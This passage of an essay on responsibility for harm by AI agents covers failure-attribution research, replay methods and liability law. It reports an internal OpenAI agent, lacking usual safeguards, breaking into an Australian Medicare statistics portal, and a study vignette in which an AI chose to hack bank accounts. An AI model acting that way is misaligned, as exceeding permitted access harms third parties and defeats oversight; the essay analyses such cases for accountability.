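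*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives more cause for doubt. It rated 13 models' explanations of their choices on a scale of moral development, on which the highest stages, 5 and 6, appeal to general principles. Most of each model's explanations were at these two stages, a far higher share than among people. Some models gave such explanations for choices typical of much lower stages. The paper's hypothesis, which it calls "moral ventriloquism", is that models have learned what principled reasoning sounds like. If so, their explanations are poor evidence of which reasons they recognise.

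Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its explanations. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found that activity in Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, differed depending on whether a moral question was framed in terms of rules or consequences, in all ten layers tested. When the experimenters shifted this activity in either direction, the model's answers shifted too. This is the sort of evidence needed for List's third condition, because changing a representation changed what the model did. But the study notes that a model can separate "two ways of being asked" without having adopted a moral theory. A model that changes its answer when only the wording of a question has changed is also failing to respond to reasons.

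Consistency isn't a reliable sign of responsiveness either. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), forcing a model to keep to one ethical framework lowered its accuracy on moral questions by 7 percentage points. Switching between frameworks can therefore be a reasonable response to different cases, which weakens Keshet's argument, since it relies on models arguing both ways.

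The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues suggests that the response can be uneven, since the patients' need for treatment was an equally good reason whether a model worked alone or in a team. These results contradict the claim that models do not respond to reasons at all. But they do not establish the regular pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require, and none of them tests ownership.

### The responsibility gap for machines

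The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when an AI system causes harm and is not a fit target of blame, there may be no person to blame either. This is the *responsibility gap for machines*. We blame the maker or operator of an ordinary machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns changes its own behaviour in use, and at some point nobody can predict that behaviour well enough for blame to be fair.

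In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war by imagining an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He thought it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that the weapon might choose its own targets, or a commander who could not control its choice. Blaming the weapon would, in his view, be pointless, because we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths.

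Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility takes several forms, such as judging someone's character, demanding an explanation and imposing a penalty, and that together these leave us with suitable responses to harm by machines. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when they occur or shown why we should worry so much about them. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp hold that every harm by a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real danger is machines that are less safe than they ought to be.

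Matthias's argument moves too quickly from unpredictability to a lack of control. Suppose 10,000 customers with valid claims send the refund agent requests like the one in the table. Nobody can predict which requests it will deny, but it will deny about 190 at a temperature of 1 and about 8 at 0.5. The company can measure these rates before it launches the service, and it can lower the temperature or take away the agent's power to deny requests. If it does nothing, its position is much like that of a factory owner who knows how many workers a machine injures each year but not which ones.

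Sparrow's commander is harder to judge, because there are few chances in a war to measure how often a weapon attacks people who surrender. But the commander or their superiors could still have chosen not to deploy the weapon without knowing this.

### Tracing harm back through training

These replies use a form of tracing. Tracing Tom's punch to his first drink leads back to Tom, but tracing the wrongly denied refund through the agent's settings, instructions and training leads to other people. This does not make the agent responsible. Because it treats the denial as a consequence of what those people did, the relevant version of PAP is the one about outcomes a person could have prevented.

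During reinforcement learning, a model's own outputs help shape its later weights, much as Luther's earlier choices helped form his conscience. But developers choose the rewards, and tracing responsibility back to the model would require an earlier act for which the model was directly responsible. If a model is not directly responsible for its outputs now, it probably was not directly responsible for its outputs during training either.

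There are usually several people to consider. The developer chose the training data, the rewards and the tests, and decided to release the model. The deployer, here the company that offers refunds, wrote the instructions, connected the tools and set the temperature. A user may have misled the agent on purpose.

Counterfactual responsibility makes it almost too easy to find someone responsible. The developer could have guaranteed that this model would never harm anyone by not releasing it, so the developer is counterfactually responsible for everything the model does. By the same reasoning, a company that makes kitchen knives is responsible for every stabbing with one of them. Tracing responsibility back to a person is plausible only if that person could also have foreseen this kind of harm and had good reason to choose differently. With those requirements, tracing can fail in at least three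 ways.

Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harm. A developer might test a model carefully and still miss a behaviour that appears only when the model interacts with another company's agents. If no feasible test would have revealed the problem, there was no earlier mistake. Otherwise, we have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

Sometimes everyone foresaw the harm and was right to accept the risk. Suppose the best doctors miss 5% of tumours, so a hospital uses a program that misses 2%. If the program misses a patient's tumour, the miss results from a decision the hospital could have avoided, but the decision was still a good one.

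The most troubling failures occur when the knowledge needed to prevent them is divided. The developer may know that a model sometimes invents reasons to deny requests, but not that anyone will let it deny refunds. The company may know what the agent can do, but not that it has this tendency. Like Ann and Ben, who each had half of a password, they knew enough together to prevent the harm, but neither knew enough alone. Blaming them as a pair does not establish which of them should have spoken or asked. We can say that only if one of them had a duty to share the information or look for it.

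The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has proposed a remedy for cases in which tracing leads to nobody. He argues that people can make themselves *answerable* for harm done by an AI system simply by taking on that role, even after the harm has happened. The refund company could, for example, commit to explaining and correcting its agent's mistakes. Customers would then have somebody to complain to, even when nobody at the company was at fault.

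## Testing by rerunning what an AI agent would have done

A company that has promised to explain its refund agent's mistakes needs to find out what caused them. If a human employee made the mistake, the company can only estimate what would have happened if he had acted differently, just as nobody can send Kurt back to the cafeteria to choose again. With a software agent, the company can often test the alternative. Engineers can save the state of a run at every step, return to one of those states, change a message or an action, and let the agent continue. They can repeat this as many times as their budget allows.

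Researchers rerun AI agents mostly to find bugs. They call the search for the agent and the step that caused a failure *failure attribution*, and they define the cause with a counterfactual.

### The decisive step

Who&When, a test set published in 2025, contains transcripts of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Annotators labelled each transcript with the agent and step responsible for the failure. A step contains a *decisive error* if the run would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action there instead. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

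Suppose a shop uses two agents, a Clerk and a Dispatcher, to deliver a fridge to a customer who has just moved house. The fridge goes to the old address.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting only this step have saved the delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk | opens the customer's file, which contains the old and new addresses | nothing to correct |
| 2 | Clerk | sends the Dispatcher the old address, with the file attached | yes |
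| 3 | Dispatcher | does not open the file | yes |
| 4 | Dispatcher | books a delivery to the old address | yes |
| 5 | Dispatcher | sends the customer a confirmation | no |

Steps 2, 3 and 4 all contain decisive errors. The earliest is step 2, so the Clerk is responsible.

The strategy test gives the opposite result. The Dispatcher could have guaranteed a correct delivery, whatever address the Clerk had put in the message, by opening the file and using the new one. The Clerk could not have, because the Dispatcher might have booked the wrong address even after receiving the right one. The results differ because the decisive-step definition covers only the Dispatcher's usual reaction to a corrected message, while the strategy test covers every possible reaction.

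Choosing the earliest step makes sense for repairs, since later mistakes often follow from the first. It is less convincing as a way to assign responsibility, because the Dispatcher had the right address attached to the message and did not check it.

The definition also has the main weakness of the but-for test. Suppose the Dispatcher had entered the wrong model of fridge in a separate step. Correcting only the address or only the model would still have led to a wrong delivery, so neither step is decisive under the definition, even though both are obvious errors.

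### Naming the step from a transcript

The method that takes the least computation is to have a language model read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure, without rerunning anything. Early results were poor. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports tests on Who&When in which DeepSeek-R1, with access to a correct solution, named the right agent in 57% of failures by hand-built teams and 67% of failures by automatically generated ones. It named the right step in only 13% and 31%, respectively.

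The labels were part of the problem. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In one run, the agent in charge told a web-browsing agent to click on something that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven cases, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

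*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids human judgement by creating failures on purpose. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, causes an error there, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. Each run's label is therefore the step where they caused the error. They collected 12,326 failed runs this way, based on tasks from 26 earlier test sets.

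Models do better on at least some of these runs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on 311 runs by an agent that plays a text game. GPT-4.1 found the sabotaged step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

But the sabotage left traces that made the right step easy to find. A simple program found it in all 311 runs, even though it scored the words of each step separately and could not compare steps. In 310 of the runs, the agent also wrote no reasoning after the sabotaged step. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored almost 100%. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

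Planted errors may also differ from the ones agents make by themselves. On another test set, a similar word-scoring program scored 66% on planted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on natural errors, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1. The two groups contained different kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain a real failure.

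### Correcting a step and continuing

DoVer, the system that Ma and colleagues built, treats a model's diagnosis as a hypothesis and tests it:

1. It divides the failed run into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a language model proposes which step went wrong and why.
3. The model writes a correction, which changes either the plan or an instruction to one of the agents.
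4. The system restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

The hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction and still make little or no progress. If they do not carry it out, the test is usually inconclusive. The table shows the results for AssistantBench and GAIA, two sets of questions that mostly require searching the web.

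| Questions | Attempts tested | Corrected runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On mathematics problems, with a different team of agents, 49% of corrected runs succeeded.

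Reruns are useful because they can expose a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the agents failed to find the arrival time of a train in Florida, and the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had not found a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run failed again. The agent had already opened that file in the original run.

In one inconclusive case, the correction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no command for that and scrolled down one page instead. It could not have followed the correction, however sensible it was. Ma and colleagues later added the command and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

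Correcting a step can make a run succeed even if the original step was not a mistake, because a good hint can make up for an error elsewhere. Ma and colleagues found that several corrections could each repair the same failure. A run might also succeed on a second attempt without any correction, because a language model's output varies between attempts.

### Redrawing a step

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) returns to a step in an agent's run, lets the same model choose again with nothing changed, and continues the run to the end. Shah repeats this many times and compares the failure rate of the reruns with the original outcome.

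Suppose the Clerk sends the old address 20% of the time. When it does, the Dispatcher neglects to open the file 70% of the time and then always books the old address. Otherwise the delivery is correct. Starting from the failed run, redrawing each step gives these results:

| Step redrawn | Chance that the fridge goes to the old address |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 |

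Nothing was wrong with step 1, but redrawing it helps as much as redrawing step 2, because the agents also choose again at every later step. So we can't identify the cause from the size of the effect. Shah instead chooses the *latest* step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference, which here is step 3, where the Dispatcher failed to open the file.

So the Clerk is responsible under the earliest-correction rule and the Dispatcher under the latest-redraw rule. An engineer can use the first rule to find where the trouble began and the second to find where the agents last had a chance to catch it. I don't think either rule has a better claim to identify *the* cause. Shah also shows how to divide responsibility into Shapley shares. In a test where the failure required two faults, their shares were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial models whose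 causes were known in advance.

Step 4 shows how a correction differs from a redraw. Entering the new address there would have saved the delivery, but this Dispatcher never enters it unless it has opened the file. A successful correction shows that some action would have prevented the failure, while redrawing shows how often this agent would take such an action. That is closer to what people usually want to know when they ask whether the agent could have done otherwise.

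### Identical copies that differ from the original

A rerun is informative about the original run only if the restored state matches the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested for this match in a simulated environment where an agent's tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that the model could not cause differences. They saved a snapshot in each of 24 states, restored each snapshot five times, and compared the copies with each other and with the original run, which had continued without a restore.

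The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

The difference came from the seeded sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the snapshot when the original run was partway through this sequence, but the snapshot did not record the position. Every copy therefore started again from the beginning of the sequence and got the same wrong numbers. When they also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state by repeating all the earlier steps worked too, because this used up the same random numbers.

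Comparing copies with each other is therefore not enough to show that a replay is faithful. Comparing final results would not have revealed the problem either, because the script retried failed tools until they worked, so the final grade was the same in every state.

Besides random numbers, a snapshot can miss data that a program holds in memory. In a second environment, restoring the saved database files at first had no effect, because the program kept using a copy in its memory. The program gave no error message.

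The main experiment involved no language model, so it does not show how often such faults change what a real agent does, but it does give a reason to check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro all rerun agents but do not report how closely the restored runs match the originals. They want researchers to publish this figure, which they call a *replay certificate*.

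### This run, or runs like it

A *pathwise* counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular run with one change, so the replay must repeat that run's random draws. To learn how the agent tends to behave from a given state, which is a *distributional* counterfactual, the draws should vary across replays.

The refund agent shows the difference. At a temperature of 1, it denies a valid claim if the random draw is above 0.981. Suppose that adding the customer's receipt to the prompt reduces the chance of a denial from 1.9% to 0.5%, so that only a draw above 0.995 leads to one. Two customers whose claims it denied ask whether the receipt would have helped:

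| Draw | Without the receipt | With the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | denied | not denied |
| 0.997 | denied | denied |

With the receipt, the agent would have approved the first customer's claim but still denied the second's. If the company reran either case 1,000 times with new random draws, it would see about 19 denials without the receipt and 5 with it. The company needs those rates to improve the agent, but neither customer can learn from them what would have happened in their own case.

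Investigators often can't get the pathwise answer, which is what the agent would have done in that particular run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched. An investigator working with a hosted model may therefore only be able to learn what the agent tends to do.

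It can also be unclear what it means for a rerun to have "the same luck" as the original run. If a corrected message is longer than the original, the agent uses more random numbers to write it, and each later choice may then depend on a number that the original run used for something else. Shah acknowledges that keeping the random numbers aligned is hard once two runs diverge, and leaves this for later work.

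The same ambiguity arises for Austin's golfer, who misses a short putt and insists he could have holed it. He would miss every exact replay of the putt, at least if determinism is true, but he would probably hole most replays in which the breeze and his nerves varied slightly. An exact replay can never show that an agent could have done otherwise, and varied replays can show only that it has the general ability to do so.

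### From cause to blame

If correcting a step reliably turns failure into success, and rerunning without the correction does not, the investigator has good evidence that the original step contributed to the failure, and much better evidence than a model's opinion of the transcript. But this does not show whether the agent should have known better.

Suppose the customer's new address had been in a separate database that the Clerk could not open. Sending the new address would still have saved the delivery, so step 2 would still contain the decisive error. The person who writes the correction knows the right answer, but the Clerk could not have found it, just as Bob could not have known which straw was long. A fairer test would use a correction that doesn't reveal the answer, such as "read the whole file before you reply". If the delivery then succeeds, the Clerk had the information and failed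 to use it. Whether it ought to have read the whole file depends on what its job was.

Reruns can also reveal abilities that an agent does not use. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented the same false claim either as the model's own earlier thought or as coming from another source, such as a user or a tool. Attributing the claim to another source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. So the models could often recognise the error but let it pass when it seemed to be their own. We might call this carelessness in a person and blame them for it. To blame a model, we would also have to show that it is an appropriate target of blame, which reruns cannot do.

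The result also depends on what investigators choose to change. Under the Who&When definition, the culprit is always one of the agents, because investigators change only the agents' own steps. But the same method can test the decisions of the people who set up the agents. The shop could rerun the delivery with a different model, or with a standing instruction to open every attachment. If that instruction would have saved the delivery, its absence was a cause of the failure in the same sense as the Clerk's message, and someone at the shop decided what the instructions should contain.

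## Who is held to account when an AI system causes harm

A customer who sues over the misdirected fridge has to sue a person or a company, because the Clerk is a software agent, which owns nothing and has no standing in court. Legal disputes about AI are therefore mostly about whether the developer, the deployer or the user could have prevented the harm, and whether they should have.

In a negligence claim, the court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whereas in a product liability claim it examines the product.

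### A reasonable alternative design

American product law applies the "could have done otherwise" test to manufacturers quite directly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary that the American Law Institute published in 1998, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant has to describe the alternative and show that the manufacturer could have built it at an acceptable cost and that it would have prevented or lessened the injury.

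Liability for defective design is much narrower than counterfactual responsibility in game models, because withdrawing a product does not usually count as an alternative design. A company that makes kitchen knives is therefore not liable for stabbings.

Manufacturers often reply that nobody else in the industry used the alternative either. American courts treat that as evidence but not as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two tugs liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

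Causation is harder to prove when a different design would only have changed how often something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital's program misses 20 of every 1,000 tumours, and an affordable redesign would have caught 8 of those 20 without missing any others. Each of the 20 patients then has a 40% chance of being one of those 8. If the court requires each patient to prove that the redesign would more likely than not have caught their tumour, all 20 lose. If the redesign would have caught 15, the chance is 75% and all 20 can win.

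Running the redesigned program on each patient's scan could show which patients it would have helped, but the developer usually controls the software needed.

### Presumptions and a barred defence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is partly a response to this imbalance. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

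A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a *defect* if the manufacturer withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes a *causal link* if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
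- It presumes *either or both* if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is at least likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The third helps a patient who cannot explain how a neural network misread her scan, but it would probably not help the patients with a 40% chance, because they cannot show that the causal link is likely.

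A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. An unforeseeable fault in a carefully tested model can therefore leave the victim without compensation. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly denied refund.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, introduced the rule. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate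 Judiciary Committee.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The refund company could not defend itself by saying that its agent made the decision, but it could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the agent's tendency to deny valid claims. The statute may decide few cases, because defendants who say "the AI did it by itself" often mean that they could not have known, which they can still argue. It does prevent defendants from using a machine's independence as an excuse in itself, as critics of List's account of free will feared developers would.

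### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, engaged. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a junction at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

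The claimants argued that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and monitored drivers' attention more closely. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026), Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. Tesla pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and said no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

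In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. The jury valued the claimants' losses at $129 million. Under Florida law each party generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

These percentages reflect the jurors' comparison of how badly each party had fallen short, not who could have prevented the crash. None of the formal measures of prevention captures that comparison. McGee could have guaranteed that the crash would not happen by watching the road. The alternatives proposed for Tesla offered no such guarantee, because McGee might have sped through the same junction without Autopilot. If both his inattention and the design were necessary for the crash, the Shapley method would give each party 50%.

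Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person does not shrink because a third party such as McGee contributed to the harm. The manufacturer would owe the victims the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from him.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). After the trial, it asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in July several groups filed briefs on its side, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. It objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, which is close to the argument that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*.

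The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Such a limit would help Tesla only if the court multiplied Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which would cap the punitive damages at $129 million. Multiplying the full $129 million in compensatory damages would set the cap at $387 million, far more than the jury awarded.

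### The human who was supposed to step in

McGee could easily have looked up, but some people who are nominally in charge of a machine have little real chance to correct it. In 2016 the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

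One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and suddenly had to do it at night with unreliable instruments. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, which years of automated flying had left them badly prepared to avoid.

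It is often hard to say how much chance the human had to prevent the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American crash investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive on long, uneventful trips. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez, the only one to face a criminal charge, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

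In a simple game model, being able to override an AI agent's decision is enough to make someone responsible for it. Suppose an employee of the refund company must approve or reverse each of its agent's decisions, and 10,000 arrive in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.9 seconds for each. She is counterfactually responsible for every valid claim that is denied, because she could have reversed the denial.

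Requiring her to have known which action would work does not excuse her either, because she knew that she could prevent every wrongful denial by approving every request. She would then also have paid every fraudulent claim and presumably lost her job. Brink and Nelkin's account of fair opportunity is better here because it excuses her, since nobody could fairly expect her to do that. The people who could have given her more time or fewer cases had a better opportunity to prevent the wrongful denials. The EU's AI Act will require those who deploy high-risk systems to give human overseers the necessary training, competence and authority, but overseers can do little with that authority if they don't have enough time.

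### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with no human supervising each step. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

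| Who | What would have prevented the breach | What they knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | limiting what the agent could do on outside websites | that this agent lacked the usual safeguards |
| Services Australia | fixing the flaw in the portal | apparently nothing about the flaw |

Both organisations are counterfactually responsible for the breach, since either could have prevented it. But OpenAI could have done so without knowing about this particular flaw, while Services Australia could have been equally certain of preventing it only by taking a public service offline.

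The delay that followed resembles the Tarasoff case, in which the university had knowledge that the parents could have acted on. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. From then on, OpenAI knew how Services Australia could prevent another break-in through the same flaw. It sent a warning 29 days later, at 2.42 am on a Thursday, to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

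The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet concluded in *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It said that developers can see more of their models' behaviour than anybody else, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. Under such a rule, developers' greater knowledge would give them a duty to share it. The game models include no such duty. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

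Whether anybody committed a crime is less clear. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Hacking offences usually require that a person intended the intrusion. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing another intrusion by an OpenAI system, points out that Britain's main hacking offence has this requirement and may not cover the careless release of a dangerous system.

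The Australian review suggested a new offence to close this gap. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would ask what the company could reasonably have done, and would not have to find intention in a machine or attribute the machine's act to an employee. Britain already has a similar offence for companies whose associates pay bribes.

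The American law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advises its clients to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved them whenever they test an agent with weaker safeguards, because this record can help to rebut a charge of recklessness. The record would also show that the company knew about the risks, so it helps only if the precautions were adequate.

### How people divide the blame

Judges and jurors bring their own sense of who caused what to a case. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examined how people make such judgments in five studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a human and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100.

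In the fifth study, the AI system in the story consisted of a language model, which planned the theft, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. Half of the 160 participants read that the user had ordered the system to hack bank accounts. The others read that the user had only asked it to make money and that the system had chosen hacking. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how likely the losses would have been without it.

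| | Cause | Blame | Likelihood of the losses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User ordered the hacking** | | | |
| Human | 89 | 93 | 20 |
| Language model | 52 | 48 | 21 |
| Agentic tool | 57 | 50 | 19 |
| **User only asked for money** | | | |
| Human | 25 | 28 | 31 |
| Language model | 69 | 70 | 24 |
| Agentic tool | 78 | 79 | 21 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without either part of the AI. Yet they blamed the user almost twice as much as either part of the AI. Their blame seems to have depended more on who chose the wrongful act than on the but-for test, which can't explain the difference by itself.

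Participants also blamed humans more than AI systems in the same role. In the third study, when an AI instructed a human to hack the accounts and the human did it, participants gave the human about 87 points of blame and the AI 57. When the human gave the order and the AI carried it out, the human again got about 87 points and the AI 47.

Adding parties to the story mostly lowered the user's ratings. A user who only asked for money had a causal rating of 51 in an earlier study with a single AI system, and 25 in the fifth study, where the system had two parts. The two studies recruited their participants separately, and those in the fifth were older on average (45 against 38), so splitting the system may not explain the whole difference. Mentioning a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's ratings, but hardly changed the AI's.

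If jurors reason this way, a defendant who used an AI system could benefit from describing it as a chain of independent components. California's statute bars defendants from explicitly claiming that the system acted autonomously, but this description could still influence a jury. But the studies measured reactions to short stories, and no participant had to decide who should pay.

### Strict liability or fault

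Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it could not reasonably have prevented that harm. The law applies this kind of rule to people who keep wild animals, and the vicarious liability of employers is similar. The claimant must still prove causation under the but-for test, but does not have to show that the defendant should have acted differently.

In 1980 the legal economist Steven Shavell compared the incentives that strict liability and negligence create. Suppose a company earns $50,000 a year from an AI agent that does $100,000 of harm to other people. A monitor costing $30,000 would cut the harm to $40,000, and no other affordable precaution exists.

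| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| earnings | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| cost of the monitor | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| compensation | 0 | −$40,000 |
| result for the company | +$20,000 | −$20,000 |

The company buys the monitor under either rule, because it would otherwise have to pay for much more harm. Under negligence, it has taken reasonable care, so it keeps using the agent and the victims bear the remaining $40,000. Under strict liability, it stops using the agent, which is the better result if the company's earnings reflect all the good the agent does.

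Under strict liability, the court also does not have to work out which precautions were available. This is a considerable advantage when the evidence is in a developer's training data and internal tests. A court that applies negligence can consider only the precautions that someone has raised.

But a strict rule for a safer technology can discourage its use if the alternatives remain under a fault rule. Suppose doctors miss 50 of every 1,000 tumours, 10 of them through carelessness, and a program misses 20. If the program's owner has to pay for all 20 misses and the doctors only for the 10 careless ones, the hospital saves money by using the doctors, even though they miss 30 more tumours. Small developers may also be unable to afford insurance against harms that nobody can estimate.

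The EU directive is a compromise. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but the product must have been defective, so it still matters how safe it ought to have been. The defect requirement protects the maker of the tumour program if people are not entitled to expect the program to catch every tumour.

Strict liability can seem unfair to someone who could not have prevented the harm. This objection is strongest in criminal law, because a conviction expresses condemnation, while an order to pay compensation need not. If a company profits from an agent whose errors it can measure but not predict, it seems fairer for the company to bear the cost of those errors than to leave it with the customers who happen to be harmed. Punishment should still depend on what the company could have done, as it would under the proposed Australian offence, which refers to reasonable steps.

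### Legal personhood

Some scholars and politicians have proposed making the AI system itself answerable by giving it *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property and be a party to a lawsuit. A legal person does not need a mind. Companies are legal persons, and admiralty courts have long allowed claims against ships. A legal person can owe compensation even if it could never deserve blame, so personhood does not depend on whether a machine could have done otherwise.

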